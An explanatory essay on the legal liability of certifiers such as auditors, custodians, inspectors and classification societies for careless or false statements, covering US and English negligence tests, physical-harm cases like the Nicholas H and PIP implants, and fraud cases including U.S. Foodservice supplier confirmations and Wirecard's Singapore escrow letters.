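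Many other courts follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute. The section applies to anyone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business to guide other people's business decisions. The supplier is liable to the limited group of people it means to inform or knows its client means to inform, even if it does not know their names. They must have relied on the information in the transaction the supplier had in mind or a substantially similar one.

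Under the foreseeability test from *Rosenblum*, an auditor owes a duty to anyone it should reasonably expect to receive the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose, if they rely on the accounts for that purpose.

Suppose a borrower tells its custodian that it needs a letter to get a $20 million bank loan. The custodian carelessly writes that the borrower's account holds $50 million when it holds $5 million. The table shows who could probably bring a negligence claim under each test if that test applied to custodians.

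| Who relied on the letter | Near-privity | Section 552 | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank that the borrower named, and that received the letter and answers to its questions from the custodian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bank that the borrower named, but that never dealt with the custodian | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| A bank that the borrower did not name, which lent $20 million after the borrower showed it the letter | No | Yes | Yes |
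| An investor that bought control of the borrower after the borrower showed it the letter | No | No | Yes |
| A trader who got a copy from a friend | No | No | No |

The result in the second row is the hardest to defend. The custodian knows exactly who will rely on the letter and for how much, yet in New York it would probably escape liability because it never contacted the bank. Lucas noted that New York's highest court had given no reason for requiring such contact. In 1977 that court had allowed one of 40 limited partners to sue the partnership's accountant, although their only connection was the audit and tax work itself. In 1992 it held that an unsolicited telephone call from a lender to the auditor was not enough for liability.

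The investor in the fourth row loses under section 552 because the deal has changed. In the Restatement's example, a supplier considers selling goods to a company on credit and later buys a controlling interest in it, relying on the same audit report. An auditor willing to accept the first risk may not have accepted the second. The trader's case shows that even the foreseeability test has a limit. Lucas thought the limit was arbitrary, since an auditor can foresee that a report will pass from friend to friend and can't control whether a reader gets it from the company or from someone else.

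California adopted section 552 in *Bily*. The plaintiffs had invested in Osborne Computer, a maker of portable computers that went bankrupt in September 1983. Arthur Young had approved accounts that showed an operating profit of $69,000 for 1982, but according to the investors' expert, Osborne had lost more than $3 million. The jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million. The California Supreme Court reversed the award because only the client can sue an auditor for negligence in the audit itself. Other readers have to prove negligent misrepresentation by showing that they belonged to the limited group section 552 protects and relied on a statement that the auditor had no reasonable ground to believe. The jury had already rejected that claim.

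In 1992 Lucas counted at least 17 state and federal decisions in favour of section 552 and at least nine states with privity or near-privity rules. Only three states' highest courts, those of New Jersey, Wisconsin and Mississippi, had endorsed foreseeability. New Jersey's legislature replaced the *Rosenblum* rule in 1995. Under the statute, a non-client must generally show that the accountant knew that an identified claimant would receive the work for a specified transaction, knew that the claimant intended to rely on it, and directly conveyed that understanding to the claimant. This is close to the New York test, but the statute protects accountants, so it does not settle what a custodian or a warehouse operator owes.

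Section 552 seems the best of the three for letters about assets. It addresses Cardozo's worry about unlimited exposure by making liability depend on whether the certifier knew the kind and rough size of the deal the letter would influence. But a certifier that avoids asking what a letter is for may end up with a narrower duty than one that asks. Howard Wiener, a California judge, complained in 1983 that liability under the section depended on chance, including what the accountant happened to have in mind. Lucas answered that courts should look at the circumstances of the engagement and not try to read the accountant's mind. Even William Prosser, who drafted the section, admitted that he was not entirely satisfied with its wording.

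### Certifiers with a public duty

Section 552(3) sets a wider rule for anyone under a public duty to give the information. They are liable to everyone the duty is meant to benefit, for losses in any of the transactions in which it is meant to protect them. The law that created the duty therefore limits who can recover, and the certifier can be liable without knowing about any particular reader or deal.

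For example, suppose a statute requires an official to grade every cargo of grain so that buyers know what they are paying for, and the official carelessly gives poor grain the top grade. Subsection (3) could cover a merchant who buys the grain at its third resale, even though the official has never heard of the merchant. Under the ordinary rule in section 552, the merchant would have to show that the official had a limited group and a particular kind of sale in mind. However, some officials are immune from such claims, and subsection (3) does not remove that immunity.

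It is less clear how the rule applies to a private firm that a company hires to do an audit required by statute. If the statute obliges only the company to obtain the audit, the firm can argue that its own duty comes from its contract with the company. If the statute obliges the firm itself to report, a claimant has a better argument, but must still show that the statute was meant to protect parties like it in that kind of deal. For example, a law that requires inspections to prevent accidents may not protect a bank that relied on an inspection report when deciding whether to make a loan.

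### The English rule

English courts ask whether the certifier voluntarily assumed responsibility to the person who relied on it, a principle from *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd* (1964). Hedley Byrne was about to place advertising worth £8,000 to £9,000 for a company called Easipower, so its bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller, whether Easipower was creditworthy. Heller did not know who the inquiry was for, but must have realised it was for a client that intended to do business with Easipower. The House of Lords held that this could be enough for a duty of care, even though Hedley Byrne had paid Heller nothing. Hedley Byrne still lost, because Heller had given the reference "without responsibility".

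*Caparo Industries plc v Dickman* (1990) limited the duty in a case about a company's published audit. The Lords held that an auditor owes a duty only if it knows that its report will reach the claimant, individually or as a member of an identifiable class, in connection with a particular transaction or kind of transaction. It must also know that the claimant is very likely to rely on the report; foreseeing reliance is not enough. The audit in *Caparo* was meant to let shareholders exercise their rights as a body, not to help people decide whether to buy shares, so the auditors owed no duty to a potential bidder for the company. Lord Bridge quoted Cardozo's warning about indeterminate liability, and his rule is close to section 552.

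Sumption (2018), in *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others*, dealt with a false reference that reached a reader the bank did not know about. In October 2010 Hassan Barakat asked the London Playboy Club, a casino, to let him cash cheques for up to £800,000. The club's policy required a bank reference for twice that amount. To keep the purpose private, an associated company, Burlington Street Services, asked Barakat's bank, BNL, for the reference without mentioning the club or gambling. BNL replied that Barakat had an account and was trustworthy up to £1.6 million in any one week.

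Barakat had no account at BNL until two days after it gave the reference, and the account never contained any money. Over four days he drew two cheques for a total of £1.25 million to buy gaming chips, won £427,400, collected his winnings and went home to Lebanon. Both cheques came back unpaid and were counterfeit, according to the UK Supreme Court. The club lost £802,940, including gaming duty. Both sides accepted that BNL had no reasonable basis for its reference.

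The trial judge found that BNL owed the club a duty, but the Court of Appeal and then the Supreme Court disagreed. BNL had addressed its reply to Burlington and had no reason to think that Burlington was acting for anyone else. Sumption held that a certifier owes a claimant a duty only if it knows that the claimant is likely to receive its statement and rely on it, and that this is part of the statement's purpose. BNL did owe Burlington a duty, but Burlington had lost nothing.

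The club argued that it should be able to step into Burlington's place. If an agent makes a contract without revealing that they are acting for someone else, English law usually lets that other person enforce it, and *Hedley Byrne* had described the relationship needed for a duty of care as "equivalent to contract". Sumption replied that the contract rule was a historical anomaly that links people who have had no real dealings with each other. A duty of care depends on a real relationship, and there was none between BNL and the club.

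Lord Mance agreed, though he thought BNL very lucky. In his view, the club should have won if Burlington had said it was asking on behalf of a client, even an unnamed one. He also did not think it mattered that BNL knew nothing about the gambling, since the bank had shown no interest in what kind of business Barakat was planning. The club would probably have lost under section 552 as well, because BNL did not know that Burlington meant to pass the reference on.

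### When disclaimers work

Under the English rule, a reader who sees a clear disclaimer of responsibility before acting will struggle to show that the certifier assumed any. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 later limited such disclaimers. A business can now use a notice to exclude liability for negligence to another business only if the notice is reasonable, and separate legislation protects consumers. In *Smith v Bush* (1990), the Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house, who had paid for the valuation and could not realistically be expected to commission another. A bank with its own advisers would find it harder to argue that a disclaimer was unreasonable.

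US courts are less predictable. Goldberg found them suspicious of inspectors' attempts to limit their liability, especially when the claimant had never agreed to the limit. In one case, a marine surveyor's report included terms that limited liability to the survey fee and treated any use of the report as acceptance of that limit. The appeal court found no evidence that the companies claiming for a lost cargo had agreed. In another case, a magistrate refused to enforce a disclaimer on the certificates because he concluded that enforcing it would make carelessness more likely.

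The price list of Saybolt, which tests petroleum cargoes, limited the company's liability to twice its fee. One court enforced the limit, but only after finding that Saybolt had not been grossly negligent. Saybolt therefore owed at most $400 for an inspection that had cost $200. Another court declined to enforce the limit without a trial because the two sides disagreed about whether customers treated the price list as part of the contract. Three other decisions on claims that Saybolt was negligent did not mention the limit.

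By contrast, US courts usually enforce an agreement between buyer and seller that the inspector's figure is final, unless there was fraud, bad faith or gross error. It is unclear how large an error must be to count as gross. One court upheld a figure that was wrong by 1.7 percent, at a cost of about $42,000, while another set aside a figure that was wrong by 2.4 percent, partly because about $374,000 was at stake. If the finality clause and the inspector's disclaimer are both valid, the buyer can recover from neither the seller nor the inspector, so a buyer should read the two together.

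A certifier is better protected if it limits from the start who may rely on its letter. The Restatement gives the example of an auditor who agrees to an audit on the express understanding that the report will go only to one bank. If the client shows it to other lenders, the auditor owes them no duty. Such a restriction limits who is owed a duty, whereas a liability cap tries to limit the damages for breaching one.

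None of this wording helps a certifier that lies about its own work. Under the reasoning in *Ultramares*, a firm that writes "We counted the assets on Monday" without having counted anything has claimed knowledge it does not have. It may be liable for fraud even if it believed the assets were there. A disclaimer of responsibility for errors is unlikely to protect it.

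## Careless certificates and physical harm

When a careless certificate leads to physical injury, courts require less of a connection between certifier and victim than section 552 does when a lender loses money. A passenger hurt in a plane crash can sue the inspector who certified the plane as safe, even if the passenger never saw the certificate.

Reliance matters in the lender's case because the letter did harm only by persuading the lender to lend. A passenger injured by a defective plane need not have read the certificate, because it contributed to the injury by allowing the plane to take off.

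Physical danger also limits how many people can claim, which eases Cardozo's worry about indeterminate liability. A faulty light aircraft can hurt only the people on board and anyone underneath. A product sold in large numbers can hurt many more. One French manufacturer's breast implants are thought to have affected some 300,000 women in 65 countries, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*, and a widely used AI system could put far more people at risk. But each of those women had an implant, whereas people who never dealt with a company can lose money because its accounts were wrong.

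### The American rules

Two sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts deal with physical harm, which includes damage to property. Under section 311, someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when the recipient reasonably acts on it. The victim may be the recipient or anyone else the speaker should expect the action to endanger. The speaker can be careless either in checking the facts or in passing them on.

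Section 324A is about services. It applies to anyone who undertakes work for a client, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the work is necessary to protect other people or their property. If careless work then leads to physical harm to one of those people, whoever did the work is liable in any of these situations:

- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The client owed the victim a duty, and the person doing the work had taken it on.
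- The harm happened because the client or the victim relied on the work.

Suppose the owner of an office block hires an engineer to inspect a lift. The engineer certifies the brakes without testing them, the owner keeps the lift running, and it falls and injures a visitor. Section 311 applies because the owner acted on the certificate and visitors were obviously at risk. Under section 324A, the visitor could argue that the engineer had taken on the owner's duty to keep the lift safe, or that the owner relied on the engineer and so did not check the brakes. It would be harder to argue that the engineer increased the risk. Many US courts hold that an inspector increases the risk by loosening a brake and forgetting to tighten it, but not by merely overlooking a worn one.

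Neither section requires the visitor to have read the certificate. But a bank that lent money on the building and lost it when the tenants moved out could not recover under either section.

### An aircraft with the wrong propeller

English law reached a similar result in *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1998), a case about a home-built aircraft. Collins bought a kit and assembled it, an inspector certified the aircraft as airworthy, and the Popular Flying Association issued a certificate that it was fit to fly. The propeller did not match the gearbox, and the aircraft crashed, injuring Perrett, a passenger. Before any trial of the facts, the Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the association owed a duty of care to Perrett and to any other passenger.

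The association was a private company, but the aviation regulator had delegated the work to it, and the aircraft could not legally take off without the certificate. According to *The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities*, a note on the case in a maritime law journal, the kind of harm was crucial, because protecting health matters more than protecting wealth. Lord Justice Hobhouse saw the defence as an attempt to extend the rules on financial loss to personal injury. He thought it would be remarkable if an injured passenger had no claim against someone who had carelessly passed the aircraft as safe.

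An injury does not always create a duty, however. The British Natural Environment Research Council tested water from wells in Bangladesh, but not for arsenic. The Bangladeshi government sank many more wells, and a man who said that the water had poisoned him sued the council. In *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006), the House of Lords held that the relationship between the man and the council was far too distant for a duty of care. The ODG archive's summary of the case likens the council's position to that of a careless textbook writer. Unlike the aircraft inspector, who had approved one machine and could have kept it on the ground, the council had published findings about a region's water and did not decide who would drink from which well.

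### The cracked ship

The main decisions in favour of certifiers concern ships. A classification society inspects ships and certifies that they meet its standards. Without its certificate, a ship is too expensive to insure, and no sensible trader will hire it. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), three years before *Perrett*, the House of Lords held that a Japanese society, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), owed no duty to the owners of a lost cargo.

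The *Nicholas H* was carrying lead and zinc from South America when its hull cracked in February 1986. The ship anchored off Puerto Rico, where NKK's surveyor recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. The shipowners objected because this meant unloading the cargo. On March 2 the surveyor changed his mind and passed the ship as fit to continue after temporary welding. The welding cracked the next day, and the ship sank on March 9. No one died. The cargo was worth more than $6 million, but its owners recovered only about $500,000 from the shipowners because the law capped the shipowners' liability based on the ship's tonnage. The cargo owners sued NKK for the remaining amount, about $5.7 million.

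For the purposes of the appeal, both sides assumed that the surveyor had been careless, that his carelessness had caused the loss, and that he should have foreseen damage to the cargo. Four of the five judges still found no duty. Lord Steyn gave three main reasons:

1. International rules had divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and both insured on that basis. If cargo owners could recover the rest from NKK, it would pass the cost to shipowners, who would lose much of the benefit of their cap.
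2. NKK was a non-profit body that worked for safety at sea, a job that states would otherwise have to do. Fear of claims might make it defensive, or unwilling to inspect the ships that most needed it.
3. A duty could not stop at this one inspection. NKK carried out about 14,500 a year, and each cargo dispute might involve an extra defendant and an extra insurer.

Lord Lloyd, dissenting, said that the surveyor had complete practical control, because the ship would never have sailed if the surveyor had kept to his first recommendation. He also compared the surveyor to a ship repairer. NKK's lawyer accepted that a repairer would owe a duty to the owners of the cargo on board. If a fitter used four bolts where six were needed and the cargo flooded, the fitter would be liable. Lord Lloyd could see no principle that would excuse a surveyor who had told the fitter that four were enough. On the number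 of possible claims, he would have distinguished an emergency inspection with cargo on board from a routine periodic one.

Lord Lloyd had the better argument about control, and even Lord Steyn accepted that classification societies decide in practice whether a damaged ship may finish its voyage. Lord Steyn's best point is that the cargo owners had agreed to a limited claim against the shipowners and could readily insure against the shortfall. But a ship's crew has not agreed to any such limit, and Lord Lloyd thought it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed them a duty. NKK's lawyer was inclined to agree. Hobhouse later said in *Perrett* that *Marc Rich* had no relevance to personal injury. Mondaq reports that a Greek judge found a classification society's technical director guilty of negligence over the *Iron Antonis*, which sank in 1994 with all 24 crew.

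The cargo owners might have done better under section 324A, which expressly protects property.

### A fee of $85,000 and a claim for $264 million

Sundance, a cruise company, had a car ferry converted into a cruise ship at a Swedish shipyard and paid the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) $85,000 to inspect it. In June 1984 ABS certified that the ship met international safety rules and ABS's own standards. Less than two weeks later the ship hit a rock off British Columbia. It was supposed to stay afloat with any two of its 13 watertight compartments flooded, and at first only two flooded. Water then spread through two holes in an internal wall and through waste pipes that lacked valves, and the ship sank at a nearby pier. Some passengers and crew were hurt. Sundance sued ABS for $264 million, including punitive damages.

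In *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the Second Circuit ruled for the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS). The ship flew the Bahamian flag, and Bahamian law gave ABS immunity for the safety certificates it had issued in good faith on the government's behalf. The immunity did not cover a separate classification certificate, which Sundance needed for insurance. The court rejected the claim over that certificate partly because ABS's fee was so small compared with the sum claimed, which the court called strong evidence that the parties had not meant ABS to bear such a risk.

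The claim was about 3,100 times the fee. In its closing paragraph, the court put it at 700 times, which would fit a claim of about $60 million, and did not explain the difference. But a large multiple proves little unless we know how often such losses happen. If one inspection in 30,000 led to a $264 million award, the average cost would be $8,800 per inspection, about a tenth of ABS's fee. If it were one in 3,000, the average cost would be $88,000, more than the entire fee. The court asserted that the industry could not survive such liability but gave no figure for the frequency. A year later, the same court rejected a similar inference in the SGS barley case, where the claim was 16,000 times the fee.

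The fee is evidence only of what Sundance and ABS agreed between themselves, and an injured passenger took no part in that agreement. If a low fee defeated passengers' claims too, hardly any safety inspector would be liable to anyone, because inspecting a lift or an aircraft costs far less than the injuries a faulty one can cause.

The court's other, stronger reason was that Sundance had controlled the conversion and maintenance of the ship, and the law did not allow it to pass its duty to provide a seaworthy ship to anyone else. ABS had never received plans of the waste pipes. The court compared Sundance to a driver who crashes and then sues the authority that issued the driving licence. It treated injured third parties who had relied on the certificates as a different case, citing *Glanzer* and *Ultramares*. The second citation was less apt, because Cardozo had rejected the negligence claim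 in *Ultramares*.

English law also treats the inspected business differently from the people an inspection protects. In *Harris v Evans and Health and Safety Executive* (1998), the operators of a bungee jump complained that a safety inspector had carelessly demanded too much of them. The Court of Appeal held that he owed his duty to the public and not to the operators.

### The breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants sold across Europe. It appointed TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, a private firm that carries out the checks EU law requires before a medical device goes on sale. TÜV Rheinland had to audit PIP's quality system, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone. PIP became insolvent, so women who had received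 the implants sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that it could have discovered the fraud by reviewing PIP's business records, visiting unannounced and testing the products, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive then in force did not generally require notified bodies to do any of these things. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, note that the court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients but left national courts to decide whether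 patients could sue them.

The ruling gave patients limited protection against a manufacturer that prepared for its audits, because an auditor that always announces its visits is less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to act. Under the EU regulation that replaced the directive in May 2021, notified bodies must now carry out unannounced audits of manufacturers at least once every five years.

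In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it. An appeal court overturned that judgment in 2015. In January 2017, Toulon's commercial court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 claimants, €60 million in total. DW reported that TÜV Rheinland maintained PIP had duped its inspectors with false documents. France's highest civil court set aside the 2015 decision in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021.

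German courts at first rejected the claims, and the Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's in June 2017. In February 2020, however, the same court held that a notified body can be liable to patients if it breaches its duties. That case was brought by a health insurer, and the court sent it back to a lower court. Patients can therefore sue in both countries in principle. A claimant must still prove her own injury, and in Germany she must also show what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed.

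### Why the outcomes differ

Control over the danger explains why the aircraft inspector owed a duty and the water researchers did not. It also explains why Sundance, which controlled its own ship, lost. It does not explain *Marc Rich*, where the court found no duty even though the surveyor could in practice have kept the ship in port.

A certifier's public function can count for or against a duty of care. In *Perrett* it supported a duty, because the association did the regulator's work and passengers depended on it, while in *Marc Rich* NKK's public role counted against one. It makes more sense to ask whom the function is meant to protect. Lord Steyn described NKK's purpose as the safety of lives and ships, but the founding document he quoted refers to "life and property at sea", which would include the cargo.

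Insurance is a better reason to treat cargo owners differently from passengers and patients. Traders routinely insure their goods for their full value, but few people can insure themselves fully against a lifelong injury. Certifiers may also lack insurance. After the boxer Michael Watson suffered brain damage in a 1991 fight, courts held the British Boxing Board of Control liable for inadequate ringside medical arrangements. The board had no insurance for his claim of about £1 million and went into administrative receivership, according to Insurance Times. Lord Steyn's fear that claims could weaken a safety body was therefore reasonable, although NKK was far larger than the boxing board.

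Warning signs matter mainly once a duty exists, because they help show whether the certifier was careless. NKK's surveyor had seen the cracks and recommended permanent repairs before he gave way to the shipowners. A court could easily have found carelessness on those facts, so the case depended on whether he owed the cargo owners a duty. TÜV Rheinland says PIP hid the evidence from it. If so, a patient has to show that a careful auditor would have seen through the deception or looked somewhere PIP had not prepared.

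## Signing a letter known to be false

A lender suing over a careless letter has to show that the certifier owed it a duty of care, which the finance company in *Ultramares* and the Playboy Club both failed to do. If the certifier lied, the lender can sue for the loss the lie caused without showing a duty of care. English law calls this claim deceit, and American lawyers usually call it fraud.

The House of Lords defined the dishonesty required for fraud in *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company in Plymouth could use horses, but needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, to use steam. Its directors issued a prospectus saying it had the right to use steam. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, the Board refused consent for most of the line, and the company failed. Peek sued the directors and lost because they had honestly believed what they wrote. Lord Herschell said that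 a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. A court may doubt that anyone really held an absurd belief, but someone who honestly believes a false statement does not commit fraud by making it, even if they were careless in believing it.

The claimant must also show that the speaker meant the claimant to act on the statement, and that acting on it led to the loss. The speaker's motive does not matter. Suppose a bank clerk can see that an account holds $5 million but signs a letter confirming $50 million, because the customer has promised to pay in the rest by Friday. Even if the clerk expects nobody to be hurt, the clerk has committed deceit if a lender relies on the letter and loses money.

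Deceit is harder to prove when the letter goes to an auditor, because the auditor reads the letter but does not invest, and the investors who lose money have never seen it. In the United States, the SEC can instead pursue the signer for helping the company commit fraud.

### Helping with someone else's fraud

Private investors cannot sue for aiding and abetting under federal securities law, but the SEC can. According to the National Law Review's *Second Circuit Expands Scope of SEC Aiding and Abetting Claims*, the agency must prove that someone else committed a securities violation, that the defendant knew of it, and that the defendant substantially assisted it.

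Since 2010, the SEC has been able to hold people liable for recklessly assisting a securities violation, even if they didn't know about it. Courts had disagreed for years about whether recklessness was enough. As Slovick recounts in *Scienter and Section 20(e)* (2008), the Supreme Court took up the question in 1994 but never answered it, because it decided that private investors could not bring the claim. The following year, Congress confirmed that the SEC could act against anyone who "knowingly" gives substantial assistance. The SEC argued that reckless helpers were liable too, but Thomas Griesa, a federal judge in New York, required actual knowledge, according to Compliance Week. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then added the words "or recklessly" to the statute.

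The signer must have known of the other party's violation or been reckless about it, so knowing that the letter was false may not be enough. For example, a supplier might confirm an inflated debt believing that its customer wants the figure for an internal sales target. The supplier has lied, but it has not knowingly helped anyone deceive investors. This excuse is much weaker if the letter is addressed to the customer's auditors.

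*SEC v. Apuzzo* dealt with how much help counts as substantial. Joseph Apuzzo was finance chief of Terex, which made construction equipment. The SEC alleged that URI, an equipment rental company, had recorded revenue from sales too early and had secretly agreed to cover Terex's losses on the deals. According to Vedder Price's summary of the complaint, the SEC accused Apuzzo of signing agreements and approving inflated invoices to hide URI's payments to Terex.

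The trial judge accepted that the SEC had adequately alleged knowledge. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Prevails In The Second Circuit On Aiding And Abetting Claim*, he dismissed the case because the agency had not alleged that Apuzzo's help was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause direct enough for the law to hold him responsible. The Second Circuit reinstated the case in 2012 in an opinion by Judge Rakoff, who took his test from a 1938 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. That test requires the helper to have associated himself with the venture in some way, taken part in it as something he wished to bring about, and tried by his actions to make it succeed.

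The Second Circuit limited the proximate cause requirement to private lawsuits, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Second Circuit Clarifies Standard for SEC Claims Against Aiders and Abettors*. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC v. Apuzzo* reports that the court also said strong proof of knowledge may make substantial assistance easier to prove.

The decision makes it easier to pursue people who sign false confirmations. When a company collects false letters from dozens of suppliers, no single letter may account for the investors' losses, and under a proximate-cause rule each signer could blame the others. But someone who knew a lot could now be liable mainly for that knowledge, even if they did very little. Hand's requirement that the helper wanted the venture to succeed guards against this, as long as courts do not infer that wish from knowledge alone.

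### One debt, two figures

U.S. Foodservice, a food distributor owned by the Dutch group Royal Ahold, depended for its profits on promotional allowances, which were rebates from suppliers based mostly on how much it bought from them. According to the SEC's *Complaint*, filed in January 2007, its executives invented allowances to cover any shortfall against their profit targets. The overstatement came to at least $700 million over 2001 and 2002. Its auditors, Deloitte & Touche, relied on suppliers to confirm the amounts, so the executives needed suppliers to sign false letters.

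One of the suppliers was Koch Poultry, a frozen chicken seller owned by Joseph Grendys. In January 2002 U.S. Foodservice sent Grendys a letter to sign and return to Deloitte. The letter started with the $1,650,000 that Koch had owed a year earlier, subtracted $2,315,725 of payments and deductions, and added $3,850,000 of new allowances, which left $3,184,275. A statement beneath the figures confirmed that the information was correct "except as noted below". Grendys signed without noting any exception.

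On February 7, the day he sent the letter to Deloitte, Grendys obtained a second letter from a vice president of purchasing at U.S. Foodservice. This side letter set out the confirmed figures next to the real ones, including these:

| | Confirmed to the auditors | Side letter |
|---|---|---|
| Owed by Koch at the end of 2001 | $3,184,275 | $68,075.97 |
| Chicken bought during 2001 | 45,000,000 pounds | 10,866,269 pounds |
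| Rate for the base marketing programme | $0.05 | $0.03 |

The confirmed debt was about 47 times the real debt. If the rates are per pound, as seems likely, the base programme earned U.S. Foodservice $2.25 million on the confirmed figures and about $326,000 on the real figures. The side letter also promised that Koch did not owe the difference and would never have to pay it. According to the SEC, Grendys did not tell Deloitte about the side letter.

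The promise removed one of the main reasons to trust a supplier's confirmation. Companies rarely admit to debts they do not owe, so an auditor would normally take Koch's admission that it owed $3 million as good evidence. Because Grendys had the side letter, he could make the admission at no cost.

The side letter is evidence on all three parts of the SEC's claim. It helps prove a violation by U.S. Foodservice, because one of the company's executives had written that Koch owed $68,075.97 while the company was asking its auditors to accept $3,184,275. The company could hardly explain the larger figure as a bookkeeping mistake.

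The side letter shows that Grendys had both sets of figures on the day he sent the confirmation. That is strong evidence that he knew the confirmation was false, but the SEC also had to show that he knew what U.S. Foodservice was doing. The SEC alleged that the company's staff told some suppliers that the confirmed figure was just "an internal number". A supplier who believed this could say that the side letter merely recorded the true position. However, the confirmation stated that it was for an audit of the company's financial statements. A supplier who wanted only to protect itself could also have sent Deloitte the side letter, or written the true balance in the space for exceptions.

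The evidence of substantial assistance is more mixed. According to the SEC's *Joseph Grendys et al* (2013), Grendys signed the confirmation only after the executive had signed the side letter, which suggests a bargain more than a routine favour. But his letter overstated the debt by about $3.1 million, less than half of one percent of the $700 million alleged. He could also argue that he wanted to keep a customer and did not care whether the fraud succeeded. Under the *Apuzzo* test, the SEC could reply that the letter's only purpose was to convince the auditors, so anyone who knowingly sent it must have wanted them to believe it.

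No court finally decided whether Grendys was liable. Seven months before the *Apuzzo* decision, Kollar-Kotelly (2012), in *S.E.C. v. Grendys*, refused his request for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Courthouse News' *Koch Poultry CEO Can't Crack SEC Charges* quotes her conclusion that a reasonable jury or judge could find from the evidence that Grendys actually knew of the violations, knew his letter was false or misleading, and substantially assisted. Because she referred to actual knowledge, her ruling does not show how much less evidence would be enough under the recklessness standard, which Congress added eight years after Grendys signed.

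In March 2013 Grendys settled without admitting or denying the allegations. He agreed to pay $25,000 and accepted a court order barring him from aiding further violations of the rules on company reports, books and internal controls. The SEC had also accused him of aiding securities fraud, but the order does not cover the fraud provisions.

### Signers without a side letter

The SEC sued three other people in the same complaint, who all settled before Grendys did. Gary Bell, a vice president at the food company Hunt-Wesson, allegedly drafted his own side letter stating that his employer owed U.S. Foodservice nothing. The next day he confirmed to Deloitte that Hunt-Wesson owed $4,475,159.

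Anthony Holohan, a sales representative at C. F. Sauer, had only an oral assurance that U.S. Foodservice would not try to collect. The SEC relied on emails and the confirmations to show what he knew. For 2002 he signed two letters confirming a total debt of about $34 million, one addressed to "CF Sauer Foods" and the other to "CF Sauer Condiments". The SEC alleged that both letters covered the same allowances. If so, Holohan was confirming the same money twice and could have suspected a problem without seeing the distributor's accounts. An email he had sent two months earlier also showed that U.S. Foodservice was unlikely to buy enough to earn the $2.8 million that C. F. Sauer had paid in advance.

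Michael Smith, an accounts manager at the juice producer Citrus World, also allegedly signed two letters for the same allowances. The SEC did not claim he had a side letter either. These allegations suggest that a supplier cannot protect itself just by keeping the true figures out of its correspondence.

According to the SEC, C. F. Sauer had never authorised Holohan to sign audit confirmations. Sheppard Mullin's *Liability For False Vendor Confirmations* (2006) was written after the SEC had charged 16 other employees of the distributor's suppliers. It recommends that a company send all confirmation requests to one person, have its accounting department prepare the replies, and return them directly to the auditors. Having the accounting department prepare the replies is probably the most useful step, because sales staff depend on the customer for orders and are easier to pressure. Returning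 the letters directly would not have helped in these cases, because the suppliers had sent them to Deloitte themselves. An owner such as Grendys might still override an internal procedure.

### Wirecard's escrow agent

Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash, supposedly held in banks in the Philippines, did not exist. In earlier years, its auditors had received letters about other money in Singapore.

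R. Shanmugaratnam was a director and the sole shareholder of Citadelle Corporate Services, a Singapore accounting and company administration firm. Between March 2016 and April 2018, he issued 13 letters stating that Citadelle held Wirecard's money in escrow, where a neutral firm keeps money for two parties until they meet agreed conditions. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026), the letters covered more than €1.1 billion in total. Prosecutors said Citadelle held none of that money.

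The balances in the letters ranged from €20 million to about €327.5 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin Singaporean sentenced to 10 years over Wirecard AG fraud*. The total adds balances for different dates over three financial years, so it may count some of the supposed money more than once.

Wirecard's own executives supplied the wording for Citadelle's letters, according to Alkhatib (2025) in *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard*. In February 2016, the accounting firm EY asked Citadelle to confirm what it held for Wirecard at the end of 2015. Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, then sent Shanmugaratnam draft wording. Shanmugaratnam put it on Citadelle's letterhead and emailed three letters to EY on March 29, and EY acknowledged them the same day. In May, Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran a Wirecard subsidiary in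 Dubai, sent Shanmugaratnam wording for a letter about a further €41.5 million.

EY had written to the certifier and received the March letters directly from it, as auditing standards recommend. But Wirecard controlled the letters' contents, because its executives were writing to the certifier too. A statement obtained directly from the bank where Citadelle supposedly kept the money would have been better evidence.

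The offence was falsification of accounts, which requires an intent to defraud. The prosecutors said it was undisputed that Shanmugaratnam had prepared the letters knowing that they were false, so the deciding issue at trial was his intent. Part of his defence was that he had not known of any criminal scheme by Marsalek, Bellenhaus or others to defraud Wirecard. The prosecutors replied that deliberately sending false balances to a company's auditors in itself showed an intent to defraud.

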